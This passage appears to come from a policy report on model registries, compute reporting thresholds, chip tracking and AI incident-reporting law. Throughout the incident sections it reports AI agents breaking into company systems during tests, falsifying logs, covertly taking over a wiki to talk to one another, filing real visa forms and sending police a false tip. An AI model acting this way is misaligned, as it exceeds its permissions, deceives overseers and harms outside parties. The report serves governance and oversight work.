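A registry could close most of the gap by collecting each entry in stages. When a large training run began, the developer would get a model number and report only its LEI, the planned training compute and a contact. It would add the hash of the weights and any parent models before anyone ran the model as an agent, and the remaining facts before release. This would largely answer the objection that early information is unreliable, because the developer would report each fact only once it was known. The developer would have to complete the second stage before testing as well as before everyday internal use, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face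 were taking a cybersecurity test.

### Licensing, small firms and stale entries

Critics of registries worry that registration will turn into licensing. An official has to accept a complete registration but can refuse a license. McKernon and colleagues would keep the two separate because safety standards in 2024 were too immature to be a basis for licensing. They deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also list licensing, restricted access and mandatory off switches among the measures it could make possible. If businesses may use only registered models, an official who could remove a model from the registry could in effect ban it.

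The registry can hardly have caused the RAISE Act 2.0, although the bill seems to support the critics. The bill would let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks, and it would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate the companies' safety practices. Its sponsors introduced it before the registration portal opened and cited recent AI incidents as the reason. The registry would, however, make limits on computing power easier to enforce. A legislature that wants to reassure developers could require the office to accept every complete entry and bar it from removing a model without a court order.

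The burden on small firms depends mostly on the thresholds. New York's revenue test excludes them. A small laboratory could fall under the 2024 proposal, however, because its threshold for specialized biology models is 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general threshold. Any business that used a frontier model would also have to check the model's registration, although this should take only a few minutes if the public search works well.

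Larger developers have more reason to complain about duplication. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation. McKernon and colleagues suggest that governments recognize one another's registrations. This would help little for now, because a New York filing describes a company, while an EU notification describes a model. Shared codes for companies and models would at least spare developers from describing the same thing differently to each authority.

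Out-of-date entries are probably the most serious practical problem. Many legal entity identifiers (LEIs) have lapsed because their holders had too little reason to renew them. A model registry that placed a duty on users would give developers a stronger incentive to keep entries current. If the public search marked an entry as out of date after six months without confirmation, customers would demand that the developer confirm it before they signed or renewed a contract. Renewing entries every two years is tolerable for New York's list of owners and addresses, but would be far too slow for a list of models.

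The thresholds also go out of date. McKernon and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years at that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with an eighth of the compute, 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, and stay off the registry. The authority would therefore need the power to revise the thresholds regularly without waiting for a new law.

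## Reporting computing power

Most of the thresholds that decide which developers must register are amounts of training compute, so someone has to measure it. Reports on computing power can show an authority who has enough hardware to train a frontier model and when a training run crosses a legal threshold. This information can arrive early, because a developer has to reserve its chips months before anyone can test the finished model. Compute measures danger only indirectly, so its main appeal to lawmakers is this early notice.

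A developer, the cloud company that rents chips to it and the company that sold the chips could each report part of the picture:

| Who reports | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Size of the model, amount of training data, every stage of training | Little, but it may gain from reporting a low figure |
| Cloud provider | The customer, the number of chips, the hours of use | What the customer computed, and what it rented elsewhere |
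| Chip seller | The type and number of chips, the first buyer | Where the chips went next, and who rents them |

All three may be describing the same chips, so each report needs a code for the data center. Without it, an authority that added up the reports could count those chips three times.

### Counting from the model and from the hardware

A developer can estimate its training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data:

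training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, this gives:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

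A model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations is 10% below a threshold of 10^26. If the developer's later training adds 15% to that amount, the total is 1.035 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

Small differences in definition can matter more than that 15%. A developer that counted a multiplication and an addition together as one operation would report half the true figure. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model had 2 trillion parameters but used only 500 billion per token, a clerk who entered the larger number would overstate the compute fourfold.

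The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice, which is below 100% because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. At 40% utilization, it does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so 20,000 H100s do 8 × 10^18 per second. They would take 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days, to do 10^26 operations.

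This is a modest cluster for a leading developer in late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI could have used all of them on one run at the same efficiency, it would have reached 10^26 operations in less than two days.

The two methods draw on different records, so an authority can use one to check the other. Suppose the developer reports 9 × 10^25 operations, based on the size of its model, and the cloud company's bills show 20,000 H100s for 145 days. The two figures agree if utilization was 36%, which is plausible. If the bills showed 290 days, the authority should ask what the chips were doing for the other half of the time. The explanation may be innocent, such as failed runs, experiments or work for customers.

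### The thresholds in Europe, California and New York

The EU has two thresholds for training compute. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission's first working paper had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk, though its developer may contest this. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the developer's notice to the Commission must give the estimated compute and how it was calculated.

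The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, allow either method of counting and say the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. This is realistic but leaves a wide margin of error around the threshold, because a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 could really be at 1.17 × 10^25. McKernon and colleagues wanted estimates accurate to within 10% for their registry. The guidelines count later training towards the total, along with compute used to generate artificial training data. They are not legally binding, but the Commission says it will follow them in enforcement.

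The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model, but such companies generally take on a developer's duties only if their own training used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For the 500-billion-parameter model, that threshold would be 3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than most fine-tuning takes. A hospital vendor that fine-tuned the model would therefore not take on these duties, which is sensible for the vendor but is one more reason to keep lineage records.

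California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10^26 operations. California's count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer, so the extra 15% in the example would bring the model under the law. But neither state requires the developer to report the figure, so officials will find it hard to notice a mistake in the developer's calculation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists which companies the law should cover among the early choices that will shape California's oversight for years. It also notes that Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

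### The abandoned federal reports

For about 15 months, the US government had a much more direct plan. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports on large training runs and large computing clusters. The department sent a mandatory survey to the companies concerned in January 2024, and proposed a permanent rule that September in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have had to notify it every quarter if they were doing either of these things, or planned to within six months:

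- training a model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring a cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, whose machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second

After each notice, the department would have sent the company questions about its security, the results of safety tests and who held the model's weights, to be answered within 30 days. A company that filed a notice would have had to keep filing for the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report. The department planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, with a threshold of 10^23.

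A cluster at the threshold would contain about 100,000 H100s and could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40% utilization. A developer could therefore start and finish a training run between two quarterly reports, so it mattered that companies had to report their plans.

The draft specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, but it did not fix the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and by the 8-bit count, 50,000 H100s would have been enough to trigger a report. The draft also applied the 10^26 test to a "training run", which it defined as any process by which a model learns from data. A developer could have argued that the initial run of 9 × 10^25 and the later 15% were separate runs, neither large enough to report. The EU and California avoid this problem by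 counting the total for the model.

The department estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, and expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work. Agencies tend to underestimate such figures, but even several times as many hours would be a small burden for companies that can afford 100,000 chips.

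The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024, and President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. The rule seems to have no direct successor, since the Commerce Department's main new rule on computing power deals with Chinese companies' access to American chips abroad. The 2024 plan would have helped regulators look for systemic risk more than any rule now in force, because it would have required figures on both training runs and hardware.

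### Checks on who rents the chips

A foreign developer might ignore a US reporting rule, but it may still depend on an American cloud company. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring these companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that trained a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The department had not finished this rule either when the Biden administration ended.

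A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that overseas data centers now need a US license to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. Data centers that were already above the limit have until February 17, 2027. If the points are on the department's usual scale, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, an H100 has about 15,800 of them and the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40% utilization, those chips would need ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so the limit is far below what a frontier developer would use. The scale is a good model for other reports because an H100 scores nearly the same at 8 bits as at 16.

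To comply, a data center has to find out who its customers are and where their parent companies are headquartered. A Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary in Singapore, and the subsidiary's LEI record may not name the parent. A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of several data centers, and the total would go unnoticed unless the data centers reported their customers to an authority under a common code.

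Nvidia has started to collect some of this information. Faisal, citing a report in The Information, writes that Nvidia supplies nothing to neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) until they provide a list of their customers and how much computing power each one wants. Foreign cloud companies must also earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). A regulator would find the customer lists very useful, but Nvidia has not published its requirements, and it has a commercial interest in knowing who its customers' customers are.

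### Tracking the chips themselves

A report that stops at the first buyer does not show where smuggled chips end up. TechSpot reported in 2025 that the US agency that enforces export controls had no information on where exported AI chips were. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China.

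Eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 in response to chip smuggling, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the other two would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict chipmaking equipment. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, has agreed. As of early December, Congress had not voted on the package.

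The most discussed form of tracking measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 1,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A chip's holder can make it seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip, because otherwise an ordinary computer in Singapore could answer in the chip's place.

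Developers have used H100s to demonstrate a system that verifies where chips are, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the system can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in China, but not from one in the Malaysian data centers just across the strait.

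The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But on November 30 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks locations partly by signal delay. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026),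 and Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement.

The industry also worries that foreign customers will not trust chips that report to an American server. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the bill that tries to address this by excluding consumer hardware and prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process.

Other critics find the bill too weak. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections, and give it a year to impose them. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move its chips before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors come unannounced or at short notice.

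Chip tracking would be less useful to an authority concerned with systemic risk than the attention it gets suggests. The bill covers exported chips, while most leading developers train in the United States. A chip's location also does not show who is using it or for what. Tracking would help most as a check on other reports, for instance if a data center's operator reported 20,000 chips but tracking located only 12,000 there.

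### How well compute measures capability

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the federal plan in 2024, arguing that compute thresholds may miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). The objection about missed models has become stronger since then.

Algorithms are improving at a rate that, according to McKernon and colleagues, cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance to an eighth after two years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's hardware grew about 16-fold over the two years to the end of 2025. Together, these trends mean the company could do about 130 times as much with its chips as before. A fixed threshold therefore misses efficient models that would have counted as frontier models two years earlier, and it catches the largest developers for runs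 that are no longer remarkable.

Distillation, or training a small model on a large model's output, makes it unclear what to count. Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens of text, and a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on them. Running a model uses only the first two of the six operations per parameter, so writing the text takes 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP.

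| What the developer counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the small model | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| The same, plus writing the text | 1.12 × 10^25 |
| The same, plus training the large model | 1.01 × 10^26 |

The small model is well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk by the first count, just above it by the second, and over California's threshold as well by the third. The EU includes the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This works when a company distills its own model, but a company that distills a competitor's model by sending it questions probably doesn't know how much compute went into that model.

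Reinforcement learning causes a similar difficulty. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. If the 500-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from 2 trillion of them, the attempts take 10^25 FLOP and the learning takes 6 × 10^24. Adding the initial 9 × 10^25 brings the total to 1.06 × 10^26. A developer that left out the attempts would report 9.6 × 10^25 and stay below the threshold. The formula based on parameters and tokens is no longer enough by itself, so reporting forms have to cover each stage of training.

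A model can also do better if it uses more compute while running, for example by reasoning at length or trying several solutions, but its training total doesn't include this compute. At 10^12 FLOP per token, a service that wrote a trillion tokens a day would use as much compute in 90 days as the initial training did. The capacity to run models is also a risk in itself. The 20,000 chips from the example could in theory run 160,000 agents at once, each writing 50 tokens per second, and even at a tenth of that efficiency they could run 16,000. An authority can't tell from training compute how many agents a developer is running, or whether those agents are doing the developer's research.

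Finally, developers can split training across sites. Under the federal plan, two clusters with 6 × 10^19 operations per second each would not have met the cluster test if the link between them was slower than 300 gigabits per second, even though their combined capacity exceeded the threshold. The test for training runs would still have applied, because it did not depend on location, but only the developer would have reported. If two cloud companies had each hosted half the run, neither would have seen anything unusual about the customer.

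### What to add and what to replace

Splitting is the easiest of these problems to fix. If a registry assigns a model number when a large run begins, the developer can give that number to every cloud company it uses, and each can put it in its report. The authority then adds up the parts. A report on the 500-billion-parameter model might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer and model | The developer's LEI and the model number |
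| Sites and chips | D-112 with 12,000 H100s; D-207 with 8,000 |
| Initial training | 9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Text generated for training | 1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Later training | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Parent models and their compute | None |
| Total and margin of error | 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, within 10% |

If developers report computing power separately for each stage, an authority can recalculate the total if the law changes what counts. Exact figures also let the authority see a developer approaching a threshold, which it couldn't do if told only whether the model is above or below it. Developers will regard these figures as trade secrets, so the authority would have to keep them confidential.

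A second, shorter report could give the company's total computing power and how much of it is used for training, experiments, serving customers and running agents inside the company. This would include the compute that models use while running. It would also be harder to evade than a compute count for one model, because the number of chips a company rents is harder to dispute than where a training run ends.

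Lawmakers can also update thresholds. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law, and SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend revised definitions every year from 2027. But lowering a threshold to keep up with better algorithms brings in more companies each time, including some whose models are no longer near the frontier. An authority could instead require full reports only from the ten or twenty companies with the largest computing totals, and review the list each year. That would keep the reporting burden stable, though it would miss a small laboratory with an unusually efficient method.

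Compute would be hard to replace altogether. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure risk more directly, but they come after training, so a company would have to build the model before anyone could decide whether it must report. The spending test in New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 could be applied earlier and would be less affected than compute by improvements in algorithms, but companies could get around it by moving costs between affiliates. Compute is probably best used as a first filter to decide which companies must report and whose models need testing soonest.

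The EU can already regulate models that such a filter misses, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk. One ground for doing so is the model's reach, which the law presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Regulators could not learn from a count of chips whether a model had reached that number.

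## Which AI incidents must be reported, and how soon

Incident reports describe what has already gone wrong, unlike reports on computing power, which describe what a developer could do. A law that requires incident reports needs a deadline and a reporting trigger, which is the test for whether a company must report an event. In 2026, AI agents broke into several organizations' systems, and one sent a false tip to a police department. No U.S. AI law clearly required the developers to report any of these incidents, and lawyers disagree about whether European law did.

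### The triggers and deadlines

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Developer | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | Vendor | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | December 2, 2027; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
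| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developer | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |

Both EU rules rely on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

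- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The deadlines for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models are in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The code is voluntary, but the Commission considers it adequate for showing compliance with the EU AI Act, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The deadlines for high-risk systems are in *Article 73* of the Act itself.

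| What happened | Models (code of practice) | High-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

A company has five times as long to report a death as a failed power grid. The shorter deadline for grid failures makes sense for systemic risk, because a grid failure can spread to hospitals and water plants within hours, and an early warning may still limit the damage.

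Developers rarely know the cause of an incident within a few days, so both rules let them start with an incomplete report. Under the code, they update it at least every four weeks and send a final report, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company that breaks the rules for general-purpose models, or gives the Commission incomplete information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

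### What the rule for high-risk systems would miss

The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 73 along with the other duties for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market in December 2027 will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. A hospital or bank could therefore use an older system for years without its vendor having to report serious incidents under Article 73.

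Deployers only have to tell the vendor about a serious incident, but they must do so "immediately". The Commission's draft guidance interprets this as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). In sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as finance and medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. This spares companies from reporting the same event twice, but it means many AI failures are recorded only in each sector's own files.

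In the draft, the European Commission (2025) also notes that the Act requires reports only of serious incidents, not of every "incident". In the invented case where a model misread commas, the pharmacist caught the hospital's error before it hurt anyone, so it would not count as serious. The water utility's ordering agent is probably not a high-risk system. The lender's wrongful refusals might count if they amounted to discrimination, but a misread comma affects applicants regardless of who they are. Probably none of the three companies' vendors would have had to report anything under Article 73.

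### California's higher bar

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an event that kills more than 50 people
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

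The first three require actual harm. Only the fourth could give an early warning, and its conditions leave a developer plenty of room to argue that it had nothing to report.

Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its reporting portal, described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, also accepts confidential reports from the public, so outsiders do not have to wait for the developer to report an incident. The office must report on the incidents to the legislature and the governor every year. Under California law, it may also designate federal rules or guidance as a substitute if they are at least as strict. This would spare companies a second report if the federal government ever adopted such rules.

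New York and Illinois will require reports sooner but have kept essentially the same definition, so events it excludes still won't have to be reported. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the definition.

Other American laws cover some AI incidents, though they were written for other purposes. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. Merken and Scarcella note that alarming behavior in a test may trigger none of these laws if it does not affect data, investors or consumers. Fischer and Presta say that most of the reported break-ins by AI agents did not expose personal data.

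### The Hugging Face break-in under both laws

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest test of these triggers. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* identifies the two OpenAI models behind it as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model.

Hundreds of agents broke into a company that much of the AI industry relies on, but officials in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, said that the event did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI. That seems a fair reading of SB 53. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth category could have applied. Some agents had falsified logs, which might count as deceiving the developer, but the state would also have had to show that this materially increased a catastrophic risk.

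OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but it is unclear whether the EU AI Act required it to. The Act's list of harms does not mention cyberattacks, and Fischer and Presta argue that its definition of a reportable incident may not cover this break-in. The Commission has said that serious cybersecurity breaches count, but only in non-binding guidelines. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that it was reportable but that similar future events may not be.

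The agents were also taking a test, and some lawyers say the EU AI Act's research exemption covers testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Article 55 generally applies to a model once it is on the market, and OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to the unreleased model. However, the Act's *Recital 115* refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and the code of practice covers a model's entire life cycle. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself. OpenAI also used a released model in the test, which makes the exemption harder to claim here, but a developer that tested only unreleased models would have a better case.

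The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by their agents. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and has since sent formal requests for information, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said without naming the companies that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On security, the office wants to know whether developers test their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

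### Incidents without an obvious victim

OpenAI also filed an EU report on an incident in the spring, when its agents took over a disused German-language wiki. They posted about 18,000 messages there over two months and used the site to communicate with one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nothing was stolen and nobody has shown any measurable harm, so it is unclear which of the code's deadlines applied, if any.

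OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5, weeks after its leaders learned of it. It said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behavior, according to PYMNTS, and promised to propose a framework within weeks. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

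Anthropic reviewed its past tests days after OpenAI's announcement in July, and it has disclosed other incidents besides its models' break-ins at three companies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic made public in October. The company had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model used the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

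The visa case did almost no damage, and no law required a report. But the model used a live government service as a substitute for a practice one, and a model that did the same with a bank transfer or a chemical order could cause serious harm. Other developers would benefit from knowing about this weakness.

### When it happened, when someone noticed, and when others were told

The delay before a report includes the time a developer takes to notice the incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. In July, for example, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. The police criticized the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

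Suppose the exact dates were July 20, September 25 and October 5. The incident then went unnoticed for 67 days, and notification took another 10. Under a rule that allowed 15 days from discovery, Anthropic would have met the deadline with five days to spare. Under a 72-hour rule, it would have been a week late, but meeting that deadline would have shortened the total delay only from 77 days to 70.

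California's deadline runs from the discovery of the incident. Under the code of practice, the deadline starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, which can be later still. Hugging Face announced the July break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible, so that announcement alone would not have started OpenAI's five-day deadline.

This is reasonable, because a company cannot report what it doesn't know. But a developer that checks its agents' records carefully will have to report more incidents, and sooner, than one that rarely looks. A law could reduce the incentive not to look by setting a deadline for checking. For example, if developers had to review the records of every unsupervised agent test within 30 days, Anthropic would have had to find the tip by the end of August. Reports should also give all three dates, so that an authority can see which companies are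 slow to detect incidents and which are slow to disclose them.

Developers may not notice some incidents. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, found the agents on the German wiki. Under the code of practice, developers should look for incidents in police reports, news stories, social media and research papers, and tell users and other companies how to report them. These requirements are inexpensive and could catch incidents that a developer's own monitoring misses.

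In other cases the developer knew about the incident but delayed reporting it. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. Fischer and Presta also describe a case in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google did not tell the public for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

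The Australian case supports the European approach of an early, incomplete report followed by updates. It also shows that a deadline is not enough if the company does not know whom to contact. Each government needs one staffed address for these reports. The company should also have to notify the organization its agent affected, because that organization may need to secure its systems before a regulator reads the report.

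### Control incidents and near misses in US guidance

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a broader definition of an incident that does not depend on harm. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. It uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for the most advanced AI.

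The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by their operator. The limits may be explicit, such as a ban on internet access, or implicit. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, and it can happen during development, testing or ordinary use.

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the guidance does not treat that as the primary cause of a control incident. Cybersecurity agencies have long had a definition for attacks that target computer systems, but in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. An event can be both an attack and a control incident, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without instruction.

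A near miss is an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one. For example, if a firewall stops an agent from reaching the internet only because an engineer happened to change a setting that morning, the company has learned that its usual controls would have failed.

The 2026 cases fit this definition much better than they fit the state laws. Hoefer says the visa case looks a lot like a control incident. The Hugging Face break-in, the German wiki and the Philadelphia tip seem to qualify too, assuming the operators had not authorized those actions, even implicitly.

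The definition leaves out two kinds of events that matter for systemic risk. Hidden instructions on a popular website could hijack agents at thousands of companies on the same day. Regulators need to see this kind of shared weakness, but it would not count as a control incident. The misread comma would not count either, because the utility's agent stayed within its permissions and ordered the wrong amount. A reporting system built only around control incidents would therefore cover agents that exceed their authority but not models that do their assigned work badly.

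The ten practices in the guidance range from limiting agents' access to sharing information publicly. The last three cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. Hoefer adds that the guidance creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies, and recommends that companies preserve evidence and analyze causes. The guidance leaves a standard severity score to future work, and each company is supposed to set its own criteria. Until a standard score exists, two companies could follow the guidance and still classify the same event differently.

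### What governments are preparing

The White House wants companies to report more than the law requires. According to Hoefer, its new Super Intelligence Force said after Anthropic's October disclosures that developers must report such incidents at once and promptly repair any damage. The task force held its first formal meeting a few days later and assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how developers should alert the government. The task force is looking beyond what the three agencies' guidance covers, including at hacks and jailbreaks, in which a person tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards.

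No federal law clearly requires AI incident reporting, and Fischer and Presta still described a gap at the end of November. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Members of Congress have introduced a bill that would require reports of dangerous behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight. This administration or a later one could end the White House process without a vote, as happened to the 2023 order on reporting computing power.

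On November 18, California published its own proposals to expand incident reporting, require independent oversight of developers and let the state order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments. The proposals are only recommendations so far, and SB 53's reporting trigger has not changed.

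California also has to decide how to sort the reports it receives. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* describes this as another important early choice.

### The case for wider triggers

If developers must report only incidents that cause serious harm, an authority may learn of a problem too late. Suppose one in every 500 escapes by AI agents causes serious harm. After 100 escapes, there is still an 82% chance (0.998 to the 100th power) that none has done so, and the authority would probably have received no reports. If developers also had to report harmless escapes, it would have 100 cases to study. It could see which safeguards failed repeatedly and warn other developers.

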